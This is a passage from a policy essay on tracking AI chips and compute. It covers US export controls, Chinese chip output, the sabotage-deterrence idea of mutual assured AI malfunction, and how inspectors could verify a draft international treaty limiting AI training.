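The risk depends on what the company reveals. Training methods could help a competitor go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that full disclosure "risks handing out a roadmap" for others. The total number of chips is much less useful to a competitor, and revealing it is unlikely to make the company look weak because it shows that the company could resume quickly.

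The case for visibility is that other companies can't match a step they can't see. In June 2026, Anthropic said that a pause would need the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Amodei also argues that responsible practices spread because job candidates tell other companies that those practices made them choose Anthropic. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in committing to embedded evaluators, but that is only one example, and letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up six weeks of a short lead. On the day Amodei explained the delay, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how much smarter than people AI could become, but Tech Trenches points out that they set no number or timetable.

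Publishing a company's total compute and the dates of its pause seems worth the risk, while training methods and the addresses of chips should stay confidential. The dates also have to be published promptly. If a company had paused in September to match OpenAI and waited for OpenAI to announce that it was training again, it would have stayed paused for 22 days after OpenAI resumed.

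## When the United States and China race

In a race, neither government can inspect the other's data centers or demand records from its companies. But American and allied firms make most of the hardware, which gives the United States an advantage that few countries in an arms race have had. The United States uses export controls to keep the best chips out of China and preserve its lead in computing power, and tracking helps enforce those controls. Officials could also use what they learn about China's computing power to decide how fast to build, and some strategists would use it to decide when to sabotage a Chinese project.

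### Selling to other countries with less risk

The November 2026 rule on remote access also requires a US license to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the chips might end up in China. This account comes from *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (蔺, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The officials who grant these licenses have to guess which buyers are honest, but with location checks they could find out during the sale.

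Suppose a Malaysian data center company wants 50,000 chips, and officials think there is a 10% chance that it would send them all to China. The expected loss is 5,000 chips, which may be enough for officials to refuse the license. Now suppose the seller delivers the chips in ten batches of 5,000, and sends each batch only after confirming where the previous one is. A buyer that diverts its first batch gets no more, so the expected loss falls to 500. But the buyer could wait for the tenth batch and then divert all 50,000 chips. The checks therefore have to continue after the final delivery, and the buyer must still have something to lose, such as access to repairs or its next order.

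Tracking is much less useful for chips that the United States has licensed for sale in China. A location check can show that a chip is in Shanghai, but not whether an online shop or the army is using it.

### The H200 and two bills in Congress

For most of 2026, the United States did license such chips. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions that BIS set in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what US customers bought for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures. The chips also faced a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on their way to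 China.

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that this was about 2% of the company's revenue. At $34,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips.

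Many more chips, about 600,000 H200s, were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne. Together, they have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

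The AI Overwatch Act, a bill in Congress, would make such sales harder for a president to approve. As Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) described it in January, the government would have to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for countries such as China and Russia, much as it does for major arms sales. The December version would also block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Reports in November had described a permanent ban.

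Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the AI Overwatch Act might change little at first. It would mainly affect later negotiations. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the bills before Congress would stop a future president from trading away the controls. More stable rules would also help allies, which have struggled to plan around Washington's policy changes, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out.

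The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. The Netherlands already bars ASML from selling China its EUV machines and its best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. DUV machines are an older type, which SMIC uses to make Huawei's AI chips. The bill would extend the ban to most other DUV machines. Allies would have eight months to adopt the same limits, after which the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. An earlier version barred toolmakers from servicing certain machines already in China. Eastland reports that toolmakers would now need US permission instead. Both bills are in the same defense package as the Chip Security Act, which Congress had not passed as of 4 December.

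Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* argues that the Match Act would hurt Western firms and do little to slow China. Local suppliers' share of China's market for chipmaking tools grew from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. But the article also suggests that foreign machines still matter. Only about 40% of the advanced chips China makes on DUV machines are usable, compared with the usual 80%, and an analyst at the broker Bernstein says Chinese firms can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

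Engineers who service a machine can see whether it is running and how hard. If Washington used the servicing rule to refuse them permission, it might lose a source of information about Chinese production just as that production became more important.

### China's own chips

The best recent figures for Chinese output come from the market research firm IDC. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan) gives IDC's count for the first half of 2026, and *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (Khaleej Times) gives the count for 2025.

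| AI chips shipped in China | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| All Chinese makers | 1.65 million (41%) | At least 940,000 (47%) |

The last figure covers only the five largest of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks. Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2025 were a little over 300,000, so they have grown by up to 90% in a year.

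IDC counts chips rather than computing power, which may explain why it puts Nvidia ahead while Epoch AI puts Huawei ahead in rated speed. Nvidia's legal sales in China have included slower models such as the H20, which it designed to comply with export limits. IDC didn't say which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether it included smuggled ones.

American tracking depends on records from Nvidia and TSMC, on secret keys inside the chips, and on the power to refuse further sales. None of these applies to a Huawei chip. IDC's two counts add up to about 6 million chips over eighteen months, and roughly half came from Nvidia or its American competitor AMD. If American sales stopped and Chinese makers shipped another 2 million chips, the American share would fall to 38%. That is an upper limit on the share American tools could track, because companies sold most of those American chips before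 any tracking law existed.

Stopping every smuggled chip would no longer prevent China from training a very large model. Suppose a Huawei chip has half the speed of an H100. The 572,000 chips that Huawei shipped in six months would then equal 286,000 H100s, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 80,000 H100s for six months. Huawei would still have to make its chips work well together in large clusters, and Chinese companies need most of their chips to serve customers. Export controls can still limit how many such runs China can carry out and how widely it can use the resulting models.

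The supply of Chinese AI chips is tight for now. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and expected demand to exceed that number. The chip's price had risen by about 20%. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* estimates that Chinese vendors together will ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than double the year before.

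Without access to Chinese records, a government can estimate output from the factories:

chips per year = wafers per year × chips per wafer × share that work

For example, a plant that processes 60,000 wafers a year, with room for 50 chips on each, would make 1.2 million usable chips if 40% of the chips work and 1.5 million if 50% do. A spy or former engineer who knows that percentage could improve the estimate by hundreds of thousands of chips. The estimate would still not show where the chips go.

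### Beijing's objections to tracked chips

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator said unnamed American experts had described mature Nvidia technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling chips. The regulator also mentioned the proposals in Congress to require tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote access or control.

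A chip can report its location without accepting a command to shut down, so the regulator was combining two different risks. But a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm whether a chip that reports its location also accepts shutdown commands. Even if Nvidia published the code that answers location checks, the buyer would still need to verify that the chip runs that code and nothing else.

Beijing has since given itself ways to punish companies that help enforce American rules. In April 2026 it issued a decree that lets it put those who promote or implement "improper" foreign measures on a "malicious entity list", according to TimesLIVE's *China criticises US chip equipment bill in run-up to Beijing talks* (2026). A chipmaker that ran location checks inside China for the US government might be put on the list. If its American license required the checks, it might have to leave the Chinese market.

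Some American critics think tracking will push buyers toward Chinese hardware. In Townhall, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, compares the current bills to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the law.

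The satellite case shows that buyers will avoid American parts if the rules are strict enough, but those rules were much more burdensome than a location check. In China, tracking probably makes only a small difference. Beijing was already promoting domestic chips and requiring companies to seek approval for Nvidia's, and it held up 600,000 H200s even though Washington had agreed to their sale.

The risk may be greater in countries such as Malaysia, where buyers are free to choose. Tiahrt says that China is flooding the market, but the Huawei figure he cites is for shipments within China. Huawei can't meet demand at home and has few chips to sell abroad, so foreign customers can't switch to Chinese chips in large numbers yet. If Chinese output keeps doubling, they may be able to switch within a few years. Washington could reduce the incentive to switch by granting licenses faster to buyers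 who accept location checks.

### The missile gap

Tracking can also change how a government sees its rival. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Early in 1960, US intelligence projected that the Soviets could have more than a hundred ready to launch by the middle of 1961, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". Then American spy satellites began photographing suspected launch sites. A secret National Intelligence Estimate in September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The true number was probably lower still, and the United States was ahead in long-range missiles.

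This is the best historical case for counting a rival's hardware, but the race didn't stop. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. A count that reassures one side can also frighten the other. In October 1961 the United States announced that it was ahead, and some historians think this helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

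A count is more likely to slow a race when the government already fears that its rival is close behind. Suppose a government cuts back on safety testing whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance of this. If its initial estimate is 20%, it will cut back without a count, but a perfect count would let it keep testing in the four cases out of five where the rival isn't close. If its initial estimate is 5%, it will keep testing without a count, but a perfect count would lead it to cut back in the one case out of twenty where the rival is close.

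The American debate about China looks closer to the fearful case. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much of the AI compute sold since 2022 as China has, which gives some reason for calm. But compute is an indirect measure, because a country with fewer chips may have better algorithms. Missiles are themselves the weapons, so the 1961 photographs settled who was ahead more clearly than a count of chips can.

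China would probably learn less from an American count of American chips than Washington would from a count of Chinese chips. Most large US data centers are already in public databases, so Beijing can see roughly how far behind it is. Washington could act on a count of Chinese chips without publishing it. Publishing it could correct exaggerated claims in Congress, but it could also show China which of its sites the satellites had missed.

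### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Some strategists want states to watch each other's AI projects closely enough to threaten them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. One state tries to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.
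2. If it loses control of the system, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it could dominate its rivals.
3. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project, by secretly degrading its training runs, by cyberattack, or in the extreme by bombing its data centers.
4. Because each state expects this response, none dares to try.

Hendrycks and his coauthors think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and allow some transparency into them. They also want states to track chips, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and small hostile states.

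MAIM fails if a state can hide its project. Barnett and Scher therefore treat the time a state would need to build secret data centers as an important open question. They also ask whether very tight security at AI companies could do harm by preventing rivals from seeing what the companies are doing.

Satellites can spot a data center, but they can't show what its chips are doing. A state that relied on chip counts and cooling equipment might attack an ordinary data center or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. To tell them apart, it would need spies inside the project or information that its rival chose to share.

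*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence, is better than a race because it slows both sides. But the paper warns that MAIM could become dangerously unstable. If companies learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, and a strike on a data center could lead to nuclear war. The paper also predicts that big data centers will eventually become unnecessary as algorithms improve and developers spread training over many sites.

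The location data used to monitor data centers would also help a rival attack them. For a large data center, tracking adds little risk, because a rival can already find it in satellite images. A registry with the address of every cluster would be much more dangerous. An attacker who knew all the sites could hope to destroy most of a country's AI compute at once, and might therefore be tempted to strike first. In the Cold War, each side kept some missiles on submarines that the other couldn't find, but a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts can't be hidden in the same way.

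MAIM also gives China more reason to be suspicious of American chips. If the United States might sabotage a Chinese AI project, it could use any channel between the project's chips and an American company to do so. In a crisis, China would find it hard to believe a promise that the channel carries only location data.

### Tools that work without China's help

| Tool | Use outside China | Use inside China without Beijing's help | What weakens it |
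|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Shows who last reported a missing chip | Almost none | Chips that China makes itself |
| Location verification | Finds chips that have left their licensed location | Only for chips that answer | Disconnected chips, Chinese hardware |
| Cloud identity checks | Find Chinese customers of foreign data centers | None | Foreign data centers with Chinese chips |
| Training-run reports | Cover Chinese models on the EU market | None for other models | Models that developers keep at home |
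| Satellites | Find large sites | Find large sites | Small or hidden sites |
| Electricity records | Available if the local government agrees | Only through spies | Sites with their own power supply |

The registry, location checks and identity checks depend on American control of the chip supply, so they are useful in a race as long as foreign buyers want American chips more than they mind the conditions. The US government can use them to track where American chips have gone, but it can learn almost nothing from them about a cluster of Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia.

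Reports on training runs depend on developers having a reason to obey the law that requires them. A Chinese company can avoid the EU's requirement by keeping its model in China, and a military laboratory would have no reason to sell in Europe.

Satellites are the only tool in the table that can find a large cluster of Chinese-made chips without spies or Beijing's cooperation. But they work best when the other side doesn't mind being seen, and a government that expects sabotage has good reason to build underground or spread its chips across smaller sites.

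## When states sign an agreement that must be verified

Under a treaty, the chip registry, location checks, identity checks and training-run reports could work inside a rival country too, because each side would agree to open its records and buildings. The information would also matter more, since it could reveal a violation. But each country would give up some secrecy, because foreign inspectors would enter some of its most valuable buildings. The treaty's limits would also do little if inspectors couldn't find the smallest cluster capable of breaking them.

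Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute provide the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, but acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

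### What the draft treaty would limit

The draft lets people keep using existing AI models but restricts new training. The last two columns below assume 40% utilization.

| Rule | Applies above | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needs approval and monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 3 or 4 |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 32 |
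| Ban on all training | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 320 |

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so developers couldn't legally train either model again. Grok 4 used about 500 times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model in a few years than it does now.

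Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between machines, or work together on a job. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would exceed this limit. Many university departments would therefore have to move their chips.

Smaller clusters are exempt because they would take years to do a banned training run. But 16 H100s could exceed the approval limit in 18 days and the limit on further training in six months, with no inspector there to notice. To make exceeding the limit on further training also take five years, the treaty would have to cover anyone with two H100s, including some private individuals. Negotiators would probably have to accept that small owners can break these two lower limits.

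### Three problems for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three problems. Inspectors have to find existing undeclared chips, make sure new chips go only to monitored facilities, and stop anyone from using the chips there for banned work. The five tracking tools help with different parts of this.

| Sub-problem | Tracking tools that help | What else inspectors need |
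|---|---|---|
| Detect hidden capacity | Old registry records, satellites, electricity records | Informants, challenge inspections |
| Prevent uncontrolled acquisition | Chip registry, location verification | Inspectors at chip factories |
| Prevent escape from control | Training-run reports, cloud identity checks | Inspectors, cameras, checks on the chips' work |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or for verifying them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include identity checks on cloud customers. These checks may matter less under a treaty because an inspector in the data center can examine a customer's work directly. The proposals cover controlling chips in monitored facilities more fully than the other two sub-problems, which is a weakness because inspectors can only control the chips they know about.

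### The first declaration

When a state joins, it would declare how many AI chips it has, who owns them, where they are, and which ones it has scrapped. Inspectors would compare this list with chip designers' sales records and investigate any difference. Suppose the records show that a state received 4 million H100s, and it declares 3.85 million in use and 120,000 scrapped. The other 30,000 may have been lost, resold abroad or hidden. If the state hid them all, it could carry out more than ninety training runs of 10^24 FLOP at once, each taking 90 days.

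Scher and colleagues don't think a voluntary declaration would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They want intelligence agencies and police to search for undeclared chips using trade records, power data, informants and inspections.

The search is difficult because a banned run needs little hardware. A cluster of 320 H100s costs about $11 million, draws about 0.4 megawatts and would fit in three or four shipping containers. Satellites can reliably find only data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly 24 times as much as this cluster.

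A higher limit would be easier to enforce. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) would set the limit at 10^27 FLOP.

| Ban on training above | Proposed by | H100s needed for a 90-day run at the limit | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 320 | 0.4 MW |
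| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 320,000 | 420 MW |

Only breaking the highest limit would require a site that satellites would be likely to find, and that limit would allow a training run twice the size of Grok 4's. A treaty with that limit would do little for a government that considers today's largest models dangerous.

With the 10^24 limit, verification therefore depends mostly on the first declaration. A cluster of 320 H100s is about 1/125,000 of the world's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project's lowest estimate of what China could hide is about 40,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 125 banned runs at once on clusters of that size.

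The treaty still has some value. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would break it, but with today's methods the resulting model would probably be weaker than those anyone can already download. Suppose the real danger starts at 10^26 FLOP. A secret run of that size would take 32,000 H100s for 90 days and draw about 42 megawatts, so the state would have to hide a much larger site or split it into smaller ones. A low legal limit gives inspectors a margin of safety, although the margin shrinks as algorithms improve.

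Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. In 1992, North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Chemical analysis suggested that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The inspectors caught the false declaration because plutonium carries traces of how and when someone produced it. AI chips don't carry such traces unless their designers add a secure log, so inspectors would have to rely more on paperwork and witnesses.

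### New chips after the treaty

Inspectors also have to stop new chips from disappearing. They could count the chips at the packaging plants, follow them through the registry and confirm their arrival. A location check in transit would show whether a shipment had gone to the wrong country. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track.

Inspectors would have to be especially careful with chips that a factory reports as defective. Suppose a Chinese plant makes 3 million chips a year and reports that 40% of them work. If the true figure is 41%, the plant has 30,000 extra working chips that it could send to a secret site. A one-point difference in yield wouldn't look suspicious, so inspectors would have to test a sample of the rejected chips and watch the plant destroy the rest.

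China would have to let inspectors into the factories that make Huawei's chips, which would reveal how well its manufacturers are coping with US export controls. China might reasonably refuse while those controls remain. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose reserves export controls mainly for countries that don't join, so the US would probably have to relax its controls on China as part of the deal.

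### Inspectors in the data center

Scher and colleagues propose gathering AI chips into monitored facilities and initially giving inspectors continuous physical access. Inspectors can start with existing technology, and secure devices could later replace some of the inspectors.

Suppose the treaty gathers the chips into 500 facilities, each with two inspectors on duty at all times. To cover nights, weekends and holidays, each facility would need about ten inspectors, or 5,000 in total. The IAEA has only a few hundred. At $300,000 each per year, they would cost $1.5 billion a year, about 0.1% of the price of 40 million H100s at $34,000 each. That should be affordable, but finding 5,000 qualified people whom both Washington and Beijing trust could take years.

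Inspectors would first check whether the chips are training a model or running one. Power and network measurements can help them tell, as they do for cloud providers. The treaty could also restrict the network links between groups of chips. Each group could still serve users, but a large training run would be much slower because it requires the groups to exchange results constantly.

If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, they could order the operator to switch it off and then check that it stays off. In the worst case, they could shut down the whole facility. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort because the operator can cut power to all the chips from one point, but it is reliable only while the host government cooperates.

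### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

A developer with permission for a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could secretly use the same chips to train a different model. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to detect this without having an inspector watch every calculation:

1. From time to time, software built into each chip records a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. It can store a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights.
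2. The developer keeps the training data, the code and a series of saved versions of the model.
3. Inspectors collect the snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to match each one to a declared run.
4. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random. They start from one saved version, repeat the training with the declared data and code, and check that they arrive at the next version.

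Inspectors sample chips to catch undeclared runs. Suppose a facility has 10,000 chips, and 320 of them are training a secret model. If inspectors check the snapshots from 100 randomly chosen chips, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one from the secret run. If the facility had 100,000 chips instead, they would need to check about 940 for a similar chance.

By repeating stretches of training, inspectors can check whether the developer described a declared run honestly. Suppose the developer saved 1,000 versions of the model during training, and inspectors repeat 30 of the stretches between consecutive versions. This takes 3% of the original compute, or a little over four days on 100 H100s for the run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If a tenth of the stretches are false, the inspectors have a 96% chance of repeating at least one false stretch. They also learn how much compute each stretch takes,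 so a developer can't easily report a run as half its real size.

Repeated calculations may not match the original results exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently when they do the same calculations in a different order. Inspectors would have to allow for small differences, and a cheating state might try to hide changes within that allowance. If a state can alter the software that takes the snapshots, it can also hide a run from the sample. Older chips may need separate monitoring devices. Repeating calculations will not reveal a run on chips that inspectors don't know about.

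### Two ways to combine the methods

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification because any one method could fail. One uses security features in the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A state that breaks the chips' security would still have to evade the monitoring devices and keep its engineers from reporting it.

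*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, covers much of the same ground. Both reports include on-site inspectors, cameras, chip registries, satellites and challenge inspections. By Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, they differ as follows:

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating declared work | Yes | No |
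| Reports on compute use | Yes | No |
| Limits on network links | No | Yes |
| Approval before training | No | Yes |
| Inspections of chip factories | No | Yes |
| Monitoring of power use | No | Yes |

The Oxford report covers more methods that restrict chips in advance, while Baker and colleagues cover more that check what the chips have done. A treaty could use both kinds. Approval before training would give inspectors a declared plan to compare later with the snapshots.

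The methods that rely on people could be ready first, within about a year by Scher and Thiergart's estimate. Many of the devices in Baker and colleagues' plan still need to be built or thoroughly tested. A treaty signed soon would therefore rely at first on inspectors and whistleblowers, and more chips would probably have to be switched off than its supporters would like.

### Challenge inspections

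Under most arms control agreements, inspectors mainly visit declared sites. In a challenge inspection, one state names an undeclared site and demands to see it. This is the best response to a tip about a hidden cluster, but it has to happen quickly. A cluster of 320 H100s fits in 40 servers, which a few trucks could take away overnight, though the cooling equipment and heavy power cables would be harder to remove in time. Inspectors should be able to watch the exits while the two governments negotiate what the inspectors may see.

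The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection publicly accuses another of cheating. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and may reveal how its spies work.

One way to avoid this is to give each side a fixed number of visits that it doesn't have to justify. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 18 inspections a year, but limited which sites could be inspected. Suppose an AI treaty allows 20 visits a year to undeclared sites, and American intelligence has a list of 200 suspicious buildings, one of which contains a secret cluster. Visiting 20 buildings chosen at random from the list gives a 10% chance of finding it each year. If satellite images and electricity records shorten the list to 40 buildings, the chance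 rises to 50%.

Arms control treaties since 1972 have banned interference with "national technical means", which are the satellites and other tools a state uses to observe another state from outside. An AI treaty could also ban deliberate concealment. Inspectors who found a disguised cooling system could then report a violation without first proving what the chips were doing.

### What happens after a violation

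Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis when inspectors detect a violation. Scher and colleagues would respond first with a process for resolving disputes, then with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. In extreme cases, members could disrupt another country's project. The treaty would then rely on the same threat of sabotage as mutual assured AI malfunction, but inspectors would have better evidence than satellites alone provide.

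States would need milder responses to small violations. A university that fails to declare 24 H100s shouldn't face the same penalty as a ministry that hides 30,000. If the only available penalty is severe, governments will be tempted to ignore violations.

A state could also leave the treaty openly and take over its monitored chips. With 100,000 H100s, it would reach the 10^24 limit in about seven hours and could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in under five months. Other countries would have to act within those months. A country with a large stock of chips could move much faster than North Korea, which expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month, and did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006.

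Scher and colleagues considered having states dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. They think a country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose access to today's AI models. That decision is a large concession, and it makes the treaty depend heavily on other countries being willing to respond quickly.

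### Who inspects, and what they get to see

In the draft treaty, the United States and China are the first members of an executive council, and a technical body coordinates the inspections. The two countries can also check each other using their own intelligence. This arrangement combines two models from nuclear arms control. The IAEA sends international inspectors to many countries, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly under their arms treaties.

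For the two largest powers, inspecting each other directly seems better. The United States is unlikely to rely entirely on an agency in which China has a large say, and China would worry about American influence over it. An international body would suit the other members, most of which couldn't afford their own inspection teams. Their participation matters because another country would catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped, Scher and colleagues expect. The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after announcing its withdrawal.

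Inspectors can use cameras to check that nobody has moved the chips, and the cameras don't have to show what is on an engineer's screen. But to check a training run by repeating part of it, inspectors would need the model's weights, code and data, which a developer is unlikely to give to a foreign rival. The two sides could instead build a computer together, inspect every part of it and keep it disconnected from all networks. It would repeat that part of the run, report only whether the results match, and then erase its memory. Experts from the United States, Russia and the IAEA began work on a similar idea in 1996, using equipment that could check nuclear material from weapons without revealing secret details of the weapons' design.

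The draft would limit training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to methods on an approved list, to stop research from making small models much more capable. This rule makes secrecy harder to protect, because inspectors would have to understand a developer's methods well enough to recognize a new one. A computer that reports only whether there is a match can't do that, so somebody would have to read the code.

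Military data centers would be the hardest case. A government might let inspectors into a company's building but not into its own intelligence agency. If the treaty exempted such sites, a single one could hold far more than 320 H100s. States would have to either allow limited inspections there or move those chips to smaller clusters that the treaty doesn't cover.

### Records made before the treaty

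A government that starts a registry now would save inspectors much of the work of reconstructing old sales. At the recent pace, the world adds more than 3 million H100-equivalents each month, enough for about 10,000 clusters of 320. If nobody tracks these chips from the start, inspectors may have to search for some of them years later, after the buyers have closed or lost their records. Inspectors would still have to search for chips sold before the registry began, but the number of poorly documented chips would stop growing.

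China might not trust records kept only by the United States, since it could suspect the United States of leaving out secret military purchases. The United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese list. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze how the two countries would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

Each government could make its records more credible by publishing a hash of its whole registry every month. The hash reveals nothing about the chips. If the government later shows the registry to inspectors, they can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the file since that month. This would prevent a state from rewriting its records just before it joins a treaty. The hash wouldn't prove that the original entries were true, so inspectors would still compare them with invoices from foreign suppliers and the serial numbers on the chips.

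The time such a registry could save would justify its cost. The 1991 START treaty took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, and AI chips usually become outdated much sooner. With a registry, negotiators could have good records from the start, before they had agreed on limits.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China aren't negotiating a treaty like this, but they held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

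During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement refers to artificial intelligence.

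In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). They scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report.

The incident channel needs some of the same groundwork as a treaty. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

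Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the meeting, held a few days after the new US export rule, as warm but without a major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

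That promise would be even harder to verify than a limit on training. An inspector can count chips, but can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or simply approved what a machine recommended. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which seems to rule out a treaty with international inspectors for now.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with small steps to build confidence, and the two governments could try one in their dialogue without setting any limits. Each could name one of its large civilian data centers and let the other estimate the number of chips there from satellite images. They could then exchange the real figures and let a few inspectors check them on site. Both would learn how accurate their estimates were and whether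 they could host foreign inspectors without losing secrets.

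## When better algorithms need less computing power

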